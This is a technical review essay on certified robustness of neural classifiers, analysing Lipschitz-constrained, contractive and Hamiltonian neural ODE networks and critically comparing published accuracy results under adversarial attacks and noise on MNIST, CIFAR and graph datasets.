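A non-expansive map cannot move classes farther apart. Suppose two images from different classes lie a distance d apart, and the whole classifier has L = 1. The difference between the two class scores can change by at most √2 d from one image to the other, so the images' margins add up to at most √2 d. If d = 1 and the margins are equal, each is at most about 0.71. In a two-class problem, softmax then gives the correct class a probability of at most 67%. Even with both images classified correctly, the cross-entropy loss for each stays at about 0.4 or higher however long training runs, which is easy to mistake for a lack of capacity.

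Zakwan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that robustness seems to require some loss of expressivity. De Marinis and colleagues, in their paper on minimal weight perturbation, call the trade-off inevitable.

One argument for this view, from Tsipras and colleagues (2019), relies on features that together predict the label well but are easy to alter. In one example, the label is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Another 900 features are each Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of 0.1 times the label. Averaging these weak features gives the right label about 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can reverse their means, which makes the average wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is still right 90% of the time under the same attack. Making a classifier robust to this attack therefore lowers its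 accuracy on unaltered data by almost ten percentage points.

The conflict in this example depends on measuring distance in l-infinity, though. A change of 0.2 in each of 900 features has an l2 norm of 6. In l2, a typical input is about 3 from the boundary of the averaging classifier and only 1 from the boundary of the classifier that uses the strong feature. The more accurate classifier is therefore usually also more robust in l2, so the example is not an argument against Euclidean contraction.

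De Marinis and colleagues cite support from a different field, image reconstruction, which Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) study in *The troublesome kernel*. In this field, a network has to recover an image from fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so two quite different images can produce almost the same measurements. If the images are 1 apart and their measurements 0.01 apart, a network that recovers both exactly needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 100. Gottschling and colleagues found cases in which networks beat older reconstruction methods only by being unstable, and the bigger the improvement, the greater the instability. But they also warn that such problems can differ fundamentally from classification. A classifier outputs a label, not an image, and has the same difficulty only where images from different classes lie very close together.

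Béthune and colleagues argue that the constraint L = 1 does not, in principle, reduce a classifier's accuracy. With two classes, any decision boundary has a signed distance function, which scores each point by its distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The sign of the score gives the label. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because moving a point by some amount cannot change its distance to the boundary by more than that. The constraint therefore limits how steeply the score rises on either side of the boundary, but not how intricate the boundary can be. Béthune and colleagues prove that a neural network with L = 1 can classify the two classes without error if they lie some positive distance apart. They also trained such a network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, a task that tests only memorisation.

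The signed distance function also gives the best possible certificates for its boundary, since each score equals the distance to the nearest adversarial example. It has limited practical use because it requires knowing the ideal boundary in advance.

Networks with L = 1 often do worse, which Béthune and colleagues attribute to the loss rather than the constraint. They point in particular to the loss's temperature τ, which multiplies the scores before the loss turns them into probabilities. Most software sets τ to 1. In the example with two images a distance of 1 apart, raising τ to 10 increases the probability of the correct class from 67% to 99.9% without changing the network. With suitable loss settings, a small convolutional network with L = 1 reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

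Even so, training for robustness can reduce accuracy. As τ grows, training concentrates on accuracy and behaves more like unconstrained training. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average certified radius, counted as positive for correct labels and negative for wrong ones. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can have an error close to 50% even when the classes don't overlap. Between these extremes, they find a trade-off on CIFAR-10, and they accept that giving up some accuracy can increase robustness. Tsuzuku and colleagues similarly conclude that if the requested radius c is extremely large, the best solution for their training method is a constant function.

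So the two camps disagree less than they seem to. If two images from different classes are 1 apart, they cannot both have a safe radius above 0.5, whatever the architecture, so requiring larger radii must reduce accuracy. The constraint L = 1 by itself need not reduce accuracy if the classes are separate, and Béthune and colleagues cite evidence that they are in MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, that evidence comes from finite datasets, and even if a perfect boundary exists, training may not be able to find it from the available images.

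### What stable networks can represent

The signed distance argument concerns functions in general, so it doesn't show whether networks built from stable dynamics can represent them. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that certain residual networks can. Each residual layer is an Euler step of a gradient flow, with a step size small enough to make the layer non-expansive. Their result assumes ReLU activations, Euclidean distances, inputs from a closed and bounded set, and a single output.

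With unlimited width and depth, such networks approximate every function with L ≤ 1 as closely as desired. The theorem limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network but not the norm of its input layer, and this limit is hard to enforce during training. Existing implementations fix the norm of the input layer at 1, which Murari and colleagues say their theory does not cover. They suggest leaving the norm free and penalising large gradients at sampled inputs, which encourages L ≤ 1 but does not guarantee it.

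Their second theorem removes this difficulty. Its networks have linear maps with limited norms between the residual layers and a fixed width of d + 3 for inputs with d components, or 787 for MNIST. Every such network has L ≤ 1 by construction. The proof uses the fact that any continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear pieces. The network stores a copy of the input in d components and uses the other three to compute the pieces one at a time, compare them and keep a running maximum. The depth therefore grows with the number of pieces, and the theorem sets no limit on the depth.

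For two classes, this result can be applied to the signed distance function. Suppose the classes lie at least s apart and the boundary runs midway between them, so every image's score has an absolute value of at least s/2. A network that approximates the score to within s/4 classifies every image correctly, with a certified radius of at least s/4. For ten classes, the theory is less complete. Murari and colleagues extend their first theorem to several outputs, but the approximating networks may then have L above 1. They leave the same extension of the second theorem to future work.

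De Marinis and colleagues' approximation paper studies neural ODEs themselves, again with dx/dt = σ(Ax + b) between two linear layers and the slope of σ between a positive minimum and 1. With enough components in the state, these networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set. They can still do so when the flow map has a limited Lipschitz constant but the linear layers are unrestricted, because the linear layers can provide the scaling that the flow map can't, as in the rescaling example. They can also do so when the linear layers have fixed norms but the flow map is unrestricted, provided the flow map gets extra phases that scale the state up before and after the main run. De Marinis and colleagues describe these phases as a device for the proof, but they report a similar effect in practice, where flow maps tend to become more expansive once the linear layers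 have fixed norms.

Limiting both destroys the property. In their example, a network with L ≤ 5 cannot approximate f(x) = 10x. This shows that the limits hurt regression, but not that they hurt classification, because 10x and 5x have the same sign everywhere and so give the same labels.

De Marinis and colleagues also bound the error that stabilising a trained network introduces. If Δ is the change to the weight matrix A and δ the new target, the outputs move by at most

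K ‖Δ‖ (e^δ − 1)/δ

where K is the largest size that the original network's state reaches over the inputs considered. For δ = 0 the last factor equals 1. This limits the damage from correcting an existing network, but it does not say how good the best network with the same δ could be. Their lower bound on the error needs an additional condition on the directions in which the two networks' states diverge, which fails for some inputs.

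They measured how the choice of δ affects accuracy on MNIST. Starting from the classifier with δ ≈ 4.65, they changed A as little as they could to reach a chosen δ, then retrained the surrounding layers with the flow map and the layer norms fixed. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, on clean images and under the single-step attack FGSM at two l-infinity sizes.

| δ | Clean | FGSM, 0.06 | FGSM, 0.12 |
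|---|---|---|---|
| 4.65 (original) | 97.7 | 49.5 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 97.7 | 69.0 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 96.8 | 82.6 | 38.4 |
| −0.4 | 95.7 | 82.4 | 45.8 |
| −1 | 93.1 | 77.5 | 41.2 |
| −2 | 90.3 | 73.9 | 41.8 |

Lowering δ to 0 reduced clean accuracy by less than one point and raised accuracy under the smaller attack by 33 points. Making the network more contractive by lowering δ below −0.4 reduced accuracy both with and without an attack. Accuracy under attack could be lower with a multi-step attack such as PGD.

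The decline below −0.4 is consistent with the concern that strong contraction also shrinks the differences between classes. Béthune and colleagues' work suggests another possible cause. With the norms of the outer layers fixed, a more contractive flow map produces smaller margins, which under a cross-entropy loss acts much like lowering the temperature. If so, a higher temperature might recover some of the lost accuracy at the same δ.

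## Hamiltonian networks that conserve energy

Haber and Ruthotto's antisymmetric weight matrix turned points around the origin at roughly constant distances. Hamiltonian networks generalise this idea with an equation from classical mechanics, in which a frictionless system keeps moving without gaining or losing energy:

dx/dt = J ∇H(x, t)

The function H gives each state x an energy, ∇H is its gradient with respect to x, and J is a skew-symmetric (or antisymmetric) matrix, meaning Jᵀ = −J. From here on, J denotes this matrix instead of a Jacobian. In mechanics, the state consists of momenta p and positions q, and the canonical choice of J gives dp/dt = −∂H/∂q and dq/dt = ∂H/∂p.

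For any vector v, the number vᵀJv equals its own negative, so it is zero. If H does not depend on time, the chain rule then gives

dH/dt = ∇Hᵀ (dx/dt) = ∇Hᵀ J ∇H = 0

The gradient points in the direction in which energy rises fastest. J turns it by a right angle, so the state moves along a surface of equal energy. If the weights differ between layers, as they usually do in a trained network, H depends on time and the energy can change even with an exact solver.

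### Built to keep gradients alive

Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021), in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design*, choose an energy whose gradient looks like a neural network layer. They apply a function to each component of Kx + b and add up the results. The derivative of that function is the activation σ, so for σ = tanh the function is ln cosh. The dynamics become

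dx/dt = J Kᵀ σ(Kx + b)

This form covers several older designs. Haber and Ruthotto's antisymmetric network follows dx/dt = σ(Ax + b) with A skew-symmetric. If A is invertible, the general form reduces to this equation when K = A and J = (Aᵀ)⁻¹, because JKᵀ is then the identity. Haber and Ruthotto also proposed networks that split the state into p and q. Chang and colleagues (2019) extended the antisymmetric design to recurrent networks, which receive new input at every step. *Discovering long term dependencies in noisy time series data using deep learning* (2020) gives their weight matrix as W − Wᵀ − γI. W − Wᵀ is skew-symmetric for any W, so training can adjust W freely, and the γ term adds some damping.

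Hamiltonian networks were mainly meant to make deep networks trainable. Training computes the gradient for an early layer by multiplying the loss gradient by the Jacobians of all the later layers. If each of 32 layers shrinks the gradient by 20%, less than a thousandth of it reaches the start of the network, and the early layers hardly learn. Haber and Ruthotto pointed out that contraction causes this, because the end state barely responds to changes in the early weights.

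For constant J, Galimberti and colleagues prove that the Jacobian Φ of the flow map, which carries the gradients, cannot vanish. They show that the flow is symplectic, which here means that ΦJΦᵀ = J. Taking Euclidean norms of both sides gives ‖J‖ ≤ ‖Φ‖² ‖J‖, so ‖Φ‖ is at least 1 for any nonzero J, any weights and any depth. The theorem guarantees only that some direction does not shrink, so a particular loss gradient may still shrink.

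The same matrix Φ determines how much a small change in the input changes the end state. A lower bound on its norm therefore helps training but limits how contractive the network can be.

Discretizing the network can break this property. Forward Euler makes a rotation spiral outwards. For a rotation at unit speed, each layer multiplies distances by √(1 + h²), so eight layers with h = 0.5 multiply them by about 2.4. Galimberti and colleagues therefore also use the semi-implicit Euler method, which first updates p from the current q and then updates q from the new p. They prove that this version keeps the lower bound of 1 exactly.

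They trained a 32-layer network of this kind on a two-class problem in the plane. The norms from intermediate layers to the end state stayed between 1 and 11 throughout the 960 training iterations, and the trained network classified every test point correctly. In a conventional 32-layer network, the norms for most layers fell to about zero, and the network did no better than guessing. But a norm of 11 means that some small change in a hidden state could grow elevenfold by the end state.

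### Preserved volume rules out contraction

The lower bound on ‖Φ‖ also follows from a simpler fact, which shows more clearly what a Hamiltonian flow can and cannot do to perturbations. The Jacobian of J∇H is JS, where S is the matrix of second derivatives of H. S is symmetric, so

tr(JS) = tr((JS)ᵀ) = tr(SJᵀ) = −tr(SJ) = −tr(JS)

and the trace is zero. This trace is the divergence of the dynamics, the rate at which a small volume of states grows. By Liouville's formula, the determinant of Φ changes at the rate tr(JS) det Φ, which is zero. The determinant is 1 at time 0 and stays 1. H may depend on time here, so the result also covers networks whose weights differ between layers.

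The absolute value of a determinant is the product of the matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches lengths along a set of perpendicular directions. If their product is 1, the largest is at least 1. Contractive dynamics would bound all of them by Ce^(−ρt), which is below 1 once t exceeds (ln C)/ρ. A Hamiltonian flow of this kind therefore cannot be contractive for any C and ρ, even in a weighted norm, since changing to one only changes C.

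If the flow map were non-expansive, the singular values of its Jacobian could not exceed 1. Their product is 1, so they would all have to equal 1, and the flow map would be an isometry, a map that preserves all distances. An isometry of Euclidean space is a rotation or reflection plus a shift, which the linear output layer could compute by itself. A non-expansive flow map would therefore add nothing to what the layers on either side can compute.

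Galimberti and colleagues' MNIST results show how much a useful network departs from this. A linear convolutional layer followed by the output layer reached 92.64% test accuracy. Adding eight Hamiltonian layers between them raised accuracy to 98.38%. These layers used forward Euler, which can only preserve or increase volume when the activation function is increasing, so the argument still applies. The network must have stretched some distances to beat an essentially linear classifier by almost six points.

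For the canonical J, the singular values of Φ come in pairs s and 1/s. The symplectic identity gives Φ⁻¹ = JΦᵀJ⁻¹, and since the canonical J is a rotation, Φ⁻¹ has the same singular values as Φ. Inverting a matrix also replaces each singular value with its reciprocal. So if a flow shrinks perturbations in one direction to a fifth of their size, it stretches them fivefold in another.

This can still help a classifier. In the earlier two-class example, where only p was informative but the lead was p + 3q, the boundary was 0.32 from a class centre. The Hamiltonian flow with energy −2.3pq multiplies p by about 10 and q by about 0.1 over one unit of time. The lead becomes 10p + 0.3q, and the distance to the boundary rises to almost exactly 1, the best possible value. If the energy had the opposite sign, the flow would stretch q instead and make the classifier extremely fragile. Both flows conserve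 energy, so training has to find the one that helps.

### Conserved energy is not conserved distance

If H does not depend on time, the difference in energy between two trajectories stays constant. This does not guarantee that perturbations stay the same size, because energy is a single number while the state may have thousands of components. Two trajectories on the same energy surface can end up anywhere on it.

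Galimberti and colleagues show this with an equation in the plane:

dx/dt = εJ tanh(x), with J a quarter turn

Haber and Ruthotto's antisymmetric example is based on this equation with ε = −1. Every trajectory except the resting point at the origin follows a closed curve of constant energy, and the time to complete the curve increases with the energy. Two trajectories on neighbouring curves therefore gradually move out of phase.

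With ε = 1, a trajectory that starts at (1, 0) completes an orbit in about 7.71 units of time, and one that starts at (1.1, 0) takes about 7.99. After about 114 units they are on opposite sides of the origin, and the gap between them has grown from 0.1 to about 2. A smaller initial gap takes longer to grow but reaches nearly the same size, so the growth factor has no limit over long enough runs. The points in Haber and Ruthotto's example stayed at roughly constant distances because they started near the origin, where tanh is almost linear, and because the run lasted only until T = 1.

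In the counterexample, the weights are constant and ε can be arbitrarily small, but the gradients still grow without limit as the run gets longer. This contradicts two earlier expectations. Chang and colleagues had conjectured that gradients would not explode if the weights were constant and the state changed slowly enough. *A unified framework for Hamiltonian deep neural networks* (2021), the conference paper that preceded Galimberti and colleagues' work, concluded that constant weights prevent both vanishing and exploding gradients.

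Over a short run, however, the growth is modest. The symmetric part of this equation's Jacobian has entries of half the difference between the two tanh slopes, so the Jacobian's logarithmic norm is at most 0.5 when ε = 1. By T = 1.2, no gap can have grown by more than a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8. In general, distances in a Hamiltonian network grow by at most a factor of exp(s ‖J‖ ‖K‖² T), where s is the largest slope of σ and ‖K‖ is the largest norm of K during the run. Galimberti and colleagues prove a looser bound in the same quantities and recommend penalising the norms of J and K during training. This penalty limits expansion but cannot make the network contractive.

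### The case for conservation in graph networks

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023) nevertheless argue in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* that energy conservation makes networks more robust, and that Lyapunov stability alone may not. Their networks label the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, using each node's features and edges. An attacker can change the features, add or remove edges, or inject fake nodes.

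They compare four kinds of stability:

- BIBO stability (bounded input, bounded output): a bounded starting state leads to a state that stays bounded for all time.
- Lyapunov stability: trajectories near an equilibrium stay near it.
- Structural stability: small changes to the equation itself, for instance to the graph's edges, leave its qualitative behaviour intact.
- Conservative stability: some quantity, usually an energy, stays constant along each trajectory.

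Like Lyapunov stability, the other three put no number on how much a perturbation can grow by time T.

Zhao and colleagues argue against relying on Lyapunov stability using the system dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −5x₂. Suppose a point at (0, 1) belongs to class 1, and the classifier assigns that class whenever x₁ + x₂ is positive at the end. If an attacker moves the point to (−0.01, 1), x₂ decays so much faster than x₁ that the sum turns negative after t ≈ 1.15. The system is also contractive in Euclidean distance, at rate 1, so the example counts equally against relying on contraction. Zhao and colleagues overstate the result when they claim that the label flips for any linear classifier, because one that uses only the sign of x₂ never changes its answer. The label flips in their example because the informative direction shrinks fastest, as in the example with p and q. They also share Haber and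 Ruthotto's objection that convergence to a single equilibrium brings the classes together.

HANG gives each node a feature vector q and a momentum vector p of equal size. A small two-layer graph network computes one energy for the whole graph, and all the nodes evolve together under the canonical Hamiltonian equations. The classifier then reads only q(T). A variant, HANG-quad, uses an energy with one term that is quadratic in the momenta and another that depends only on q. The second term contains a sine, which is meant to create many local energy minima and therefore many Lyapunov-stable equilibria for different classes to settle near.

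Energy conservation alone does not guarantee that HANG's state stays bounded. Zhao and colleagues say the state stays bounded because an unbounded state would need unbounded energy, but HANG's energy passes through a tanh, which keeps the energy bounded however large the state becomes.

### How HANG performed under attack

In the main experiments, the attacker used a surrogate model to build the altered graph, then tested HANG and the baselines on it. Supplementary experiments used white-box attacks, which have full access to the target model. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the citation network Cora, where the attacker could inject up to 60 fake nodes into a graph of 2,708 nodes. The PGD attack connects the fake nodes at random and optimises their features, while TDGIA looks for weak points in the graph and attaches them there. Among the baselines, GCN is a standard graph convolutional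 network, GRAND spreads features like heat, and GraphCON treats nodes as coupled oscillators.

| Model | Clean | PGD, surrogate | PGD, white-box | TDGIA, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANG | 87.1 | 78.4 | 67.7 | 64.5 |
| HANG-quad | 79.7 | 79.1 | 78.0 | 77.4 |
| GraphCON | 86.3 | 42.8 | 42.1 | 19.0 |
| GRAND | 87.5 | 39.7 | 36.0 | 14.7 |
| GCN | 88.3 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 33.1 |

These large differences recur on other datasets. GRAND scored 38.3% under the surrogate PGD attack, little better than an ordinary graph attention network, even though it is Lyapunov stable under conditions that Zhao and colleagues state. The white-box results matter most, because an attack built on a different model may fail to transfer. HANG lost another 11 points under white-box PGD but stayed far ahead of the baselines.

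HANG-quad's near-immunity deserves more suspicion. On Citeseer, another citation network, its accuracy was 72.2% under white-box PGD, 71.1% under the surrogate version and 71.9% with no attack. The differences are within the variation between runs, but full access to the model evidently did not help the attacker, which can be a sign of gradient masking.

Zhao and colleagues also tested larger attacks on Cora, raising the limit to 120 fake nodes and allowing more edges. MetaGIA, an attack that updates edges and features in turn, reduced HANG-quad's accuracy to 18.2%, while HANG kept 73.6%. HANG-quad's accuracy rose to 59.5% with 140 nodes, then fell to 17.8% with 160. True robust accuracy cannot rise when the attacker gets a larger budget, because every smaller attack remains available. The attack at 140 nodes must therefore have missed much more damaging changes, and the other figures may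 be too high for the same reason.

The white-box attacks were standard algorithms run on the target model. None was adaptive in the stricter sense of being newly designed to exploit HANG's particular weaknesses.

To test changes to existing edges, Zhao and colleagues trained the models on ready-made altered graphs from a software library, so the attacker had no knowledge of HANG. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, with 25% of the edges altered, HANG-quad reached 86.9%, HANG 65.8%, the specialised defence Pro-GNN 63.2% and GCN 49.2%. On the citation network Pubmed, however, HANG reached 85.1%, behind GraphCON at 86.0% and Pro-GNN at 86.7%.

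The gaps between models were also smaller under Nettack, which Zhao and colleagues used to alter the features of selected nodes. After five changes per target on Cora, HANG classified 60.1% of the targets correctly, compared with 58.0% for GRAND, 64.3% for Pro-GNN and 68.8% for HANG-quad.

Adversarial training still made a big difference. On Pubmed, it raised accuracy under white-box PGD from 68.6% to 88.9% for HANG and from 38.0% to 80.9% for an ordinary graph attention network, which put the attention network well above HANG without adversarial training. Under white-box MetaGIA, though, the adversarially trained attention network reached only 44.4%, compared with 84.6% for HANG without adversarial training.

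It is less clear whether energy conservation produced these gains. Zhao and colleagues suggest that conserving energy constrains the whole graph and so absorbs local attacks, and that it preserves each node's energy and the distances between nodes. But the equations conserve only the total energy, so nodes can exchange it. An attack on the edges also changes the energy function itself, so the clean and attacked graphs each conserve a different quantity. HANG also differs from the baselines in other ways, such as using momentum vectors and deriving its dynamics from a learned energy.

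The solver is another reason for doubt, because the main experiments used three forward Euler steps of size 1, and forward Euler does not conserve energy. For a simple oscillator with angular frequency 1, the energy would double at each step and reach eight times its initial value after three. Zhao and colleagues repeated the surrogate PGD attack on Citeseer with other solvers. HANG's accuracy was 72.3% with forward Euler, 73.6% with an adaptive solver and 70.6% with symplectic Euler, the one designed to conserve energy.

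## Hamiltonian networks with damping

A Hamiltonian flow without friction preserves volume, so it cannot shrink every distance. Damping removes that obstacle by subtracting a second matrix from J:

dx/dt = (J − R) ∇H(x, t)

R is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. If H does not depend on time, J still drops out of the energy balance, and the energy now falls at the rate ∇Hᵀ R ∇H. The simplest choice is R = γI, which damps every direction equally. The trace of the Jacobian then changes from 0 to −γ tr(S), where S is again the matrix of second derivatives of H, so volumes shrink wherever tr(S) is positive.

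Losing energy and volume does not make a system contractive. The earlier example dx/dt = x − x³ is a damped system of this kind, with J = 0, R = 1 and H = x⁴/4 − x²/2, yet it sends neighbouring points on either side of zero to opposite equilibria. Contraction also depends on the shape of the energy function and the strength of the damping.

Zakwan and colleagues worked out a sufficient condition for a neural network and published it in June 2022 in *IEEE Control Systems Letters*. Their contractive Hamiltonian neural ODE follows

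dx/dt = (J − γI) (Kᵀ tanh(Kx + b) + (LᵀL + κI) x)

Training adjusts K, b and L, which may change over time. J is fixed, and κ is a small positive constant. The second bracket is the gradient of the energy

H = Σ ln cosh((Kx + b)_i) + ½ xᵀ(LᵀL + κI) x

The sum is the energy of the undamped network. The quadratic term is new and makes the energy curve upwards by at least κ in every direction, even where tanh is saturated and the sum has almost no curvature.

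### How much damping contraction needs

The second derivatives of this energy are S = KᵀDK + LᵀL + κI, where D is a diagonal matrix of tanh slopes between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of S are the curvatures of the bowl. Two constants bound them over the whole run:

- c₁ = the lowest value of λ_min(LᵀL), plus κ
- c₂ = the highest value of λ_max(LᵀL) + λ_max(KᵀK), plus κ

The ratio α = (c₂ − c₁)/(c₂ + c₁) measures how uneven the bowl can be. It is 0 if all curvatures are equal and approaches 1 if some are far larger than others. Write λ_J for the largest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, which is 1 for the canonical J. The theorem, as the preprint *On Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs* (2022) gives it, says that the network is contractive if some ε > 0 satisfies α² + ε < 1 and

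γ ≥ √( (α² + ε) λ_J / (1 − α² − ε) )

The proof rests on splitting S into an average part and a deviation, S = βI + X, with β = (c₁ + c₂)/2. No eigenvalue of X is larger in size than αβ. The Jacobian of the dynamics is (J − γI)S, and the average part contributes β(J − γI). The J in it only rotates, so this part shrinks every distance at the rate βγ. The deviation contributes (J − γI)X, which can stretch distances at a rate of at most αβ√(γ² + λ_J), since √(γ² + λ_J) is the norm of J − γI. Shrinking wins if

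γ > α √(γ² + λ_J)

Solving for γ gives the theorem's condition with ε = 0. Zakwan and colleagues combine the same elements in a matrix inequality and use a 2019 result on port-Hamiltonian systems by Barabanov, Ortega and Pyrkin for the last step.

The damping has to overcome stretching that J causes. J rotates the gradient without changing its length, but when the Hamiltonian curves more in some directions than in others, the difference between two gradients need not be parallel to the difference between the states, so rotating it can push the states apart. With J = 0, any positive damping gives contraction.

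The theorem also bounds the sensitivity of the end state. If Φ is the Jacobian of the flow map, then

‖Φ‖ ≤ e^(−ρT/2), with ρ = εβ(γ² + λ_J)/γ

The contraction rate is therefore ρ/2. It holds in Euclidean distance with C = 1, so perturbations do not grow initially.

The preprint adds a lower bound of e^(−ρT), with a slightly different ρ, meant to show that a suitable ε prevents vanishing gradients. Its proof establishes only the upper bound, and its experiment contradicts the lower one. Zakwan and colleagues trained a 16-layer network to separate two rings of points in the plane, with ε = 10⁻⁹ and T = 0.01. With ε this small, both bounds are practically 1 for any plausible weights, but the measured norms from intermediate layers to the end state fell as low as 0.32. Trained networks can thus contract much more than the lower bound allows, and adding damping removes the undamped network's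 protection against vanishing gradients. The network still classified 99.1% of the test points correctly.

Since c₂ depends on the weights, γ has to follow them during training. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Run the network forward with the current weights and γ, and compute the loss.
2. Update the weights by backpropagation.
3. Compute c₁ and c₂ from the new weights, and reset γ to satisfy the condition.

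This needs no penalty term, but it has side effects. All layers share one γ, so one layer with large weights increases the damping in every layer. Backpropagation also treats γ as a constant in this loop, so the gradient omits the extra damping that larger weights cause.

### The guarantee at the MNIST settings

For MNIST, Zakwan and colleagues set L = 0 and κ = 0.0004 and used the canonical J. If the largest eigenvalue of KᵀK is 1, a moderate value, then c₁ = 0.0004, c₂ = 1.0004 and α ≈ 0.9992. The Hamiltonian may then curve about 2,500 times as much in its most curved direction as in its flattest.

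With ε close to 0, the condition simplifies to γ ≥ (c₂ − c₁)/(2√(c₁c₂)), or about 25. For other weights, the threshold is roughly 25 times the norm of K. With this much damping, the network is barely Hamiltonian, because the state moves almost straight down the energy gradient and J deflects it by only about 2 degrees.

At the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that distances do not grow. Guaranteed shrinkage requires a larger ε, which must stay below 1 − α², or about 0.0016. Taking half of that, ε = 0.0008, raises the required γ to about 35 and gives ρ ≈ 0.014. At T = 1.2, the longest run in the published experiments, the guaranteed factor is e^(−0.0085), or 0.992, so the guaranteed reduction in a perturbation is less than 1%.

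The theorem's threshold is exact for the following network, so these numbers do not result from a loose proof. The state has two components, p and q, and K acts on q alone, with weight 1. The curvature is then 0.0004 along p and up to 1.0004 along q. If γ is 1, the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian reaches 0.21, so some distances grow. It stays positive at some states until γ reaches 25.

### What the Euler step does

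These guarantees concern the differential equation, while the experiments used forward Euler layers. Heavy damping and long steps go badly together. In the example, take γ = 25, a step of h = 0.1 and a point where tanh has slope 1. A perturbation of size 1 along q becomes

1 − 0.1 × 25 × 1.0004 ≈ −1.5

The layer overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side, so it stretches distances along this direction by a factor of about 1.5. The exact equation would have shrunk them to less than a tenth of their original size over the same interval.

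The next table shows the two-component example at several levels of damping. The middle column gives the logarithmic norm's upper bound on the distance between two solutions of the exact equation at time T = 1.2, relative to their initial distance. The last column gives the largest factor by which one Euler layer can stretch a small perturbation at a point where tanh has slope 1.

| γ | Exact equation, T = 1.2 | One Euler layer, h = 0.1 |
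|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.005 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 35.4 | 0.99 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 9.0 |

Although increasing the damping γ makes the differential equation more contractive, no value of γ makes this Euler layer non-expansive. The steep direction requires γ to be below about 20, while the flat direction requires it to be above about 125 because Euler's approximation of the rotation adds a little length at every step.

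The stretching may not compound over all the layers, because tanh saturates and the curvature drops as the state moves away from the centre, but a formal guarantee has to allow for the possibility. If each of eight layers stretches by 1.5, the bound on the total stretch is about 26, and a margin certificate for the actual network would have a radius 26 times smaller than the radius implied by the differential equation.

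Raising κ to 0.04, the value in the two-rings experiment, would lower the threshold for γ to about 2.5. At γ = 5, the exact equation would then shrink any perturbation by at least 16% by T = 1.2, and each Euler layer in the example would shrink any small perturbation by at least 1.3%. The two-rings network also had the advantage of a far shorter step, 0.000625. The MNIST networks used a smaller κ and a longer step.

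Zakwan and colleagues do not report γ or the size of K for their trained MNIST networks, so it's unclear how far the networks were from contractive. If training kept the top eigenvalue of KᵀK below about 0.86, a step of 0.1 would at least not stretch the steepest direction. They acknowledge that discretisation may not preserve contraction and leave finding schemes that do to future work.

### Accuracy under noise

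In the six-point example, where the safe radius was 0.7 for the contractive network and 0.21 for the ordinary one, Zakwan and colleagues also sent small circles of perturbed points through both networks. Some circles crossed the decision boundary in the ordinary network, but none did in the contractive one. The contractive network's circles shrank or kept their size, as expected from a flow whose guarantee is only slightly stronger than non-expansion.

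A larger comparison, on MNIST, compares the damped network with the undamped Hamiltonian network and a ResNet, all trained on clean digits. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, from a poster by Zakwan and colleagues. The noise columns show the variance of the Gaussian noise or the share of pixels that salt-and-pepper noise changed.

| Layers | Network | Clean | Gaussian, 0.05 | Gaussian, 0.2 | Salt-and-pepper, 0.05 | Salt-and-pepper, 0.2 |
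|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ResNet | 97.0 | 63.0 | 52.6 | 59.8 | 42.0 |
| 4 | Undamped | 94.6 | 31.1 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 23.8 |
| 4 | Damped | 92.4 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 79.9 | 63.8 |
| 8 | ResNet | 97.3 | 33.0 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 28.1 |
| 8 | Undamped | 95.2 | 60.8 | 49.9 | 61.2 | 45.6 |
| 8 | Damped | 89.0 | 86.3 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 72.2 |
| 12 | ResNet | 96.9 | 39.1 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 29.8 |
| 12 | Undamped | 95.2 | 26.8 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 22.8 |
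| 12 | Damped | 89.8 | 85.7 | 81.0 | 84.9 | 72.8 |

The damped network was much more accurate than the other networks in every test with noise. With eight layers, Gaussian noise of variance 0.2 lowered its accuracy by 7 points, compared with 45 for the undamped network and 67 for the ResNet.

In exchange, it is less accurate on clean images. With eight layers, its training accuracy was only 89.6%, so it did not fit even the training data well. Galimberti and colleagues' essentially linear classifier, with no middle layers, did better on clean digits, at 92.6%. Testing a linear classifier under the same noise would have helped show how much of the resistance to noise comes from contraction and how much from having a simpler function.

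The baselines also look unreliable. Under the weaker Gaussian noise, the undamped network scored 31.1%, 60.8% and 26.8% with 4, 8 and 12 layers, and the ResNet's accuracy also varied erratically. Nothing in the theory predicts that pattern. Each figure is an average over ten noisy copies of the test set, which reduces the effect of the random noise but not of variation between training runs. Galimberti and colleagues also got 98.4% on clean images from an eight-layer undamped network, three points more than the one here, so better training might have changed the comparison.

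The preprint also contains a separate set of results with h = 0.5 and 2, 4, 6 or 8 layers, which mostly agree with the others. The eight-layer damped network reached 88.8% on clean images and 85.1% under the stronger Gaussian noise, compared with 27.7% for the ResNet. The exception is the two-layer damped network, which was less accurate than the undamped one under the stronger salt-and-pepper noise (41.5% compared with 54.1%).

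The longer step makes it a bit harder for the proposed explanation to account for this agreement. With h = 0.5 and γ = 25, an Euler layer could stretch the steepest direction more than elevenfold. It would avoid stretching that direction only if the top eigenvalue of KᵀK stayed below about 0.3. Either training kept the weights small, or something other than the theorem's contraction made the networks resistant to noise. Publishing the norms of the trained layers would show which explanation is right.

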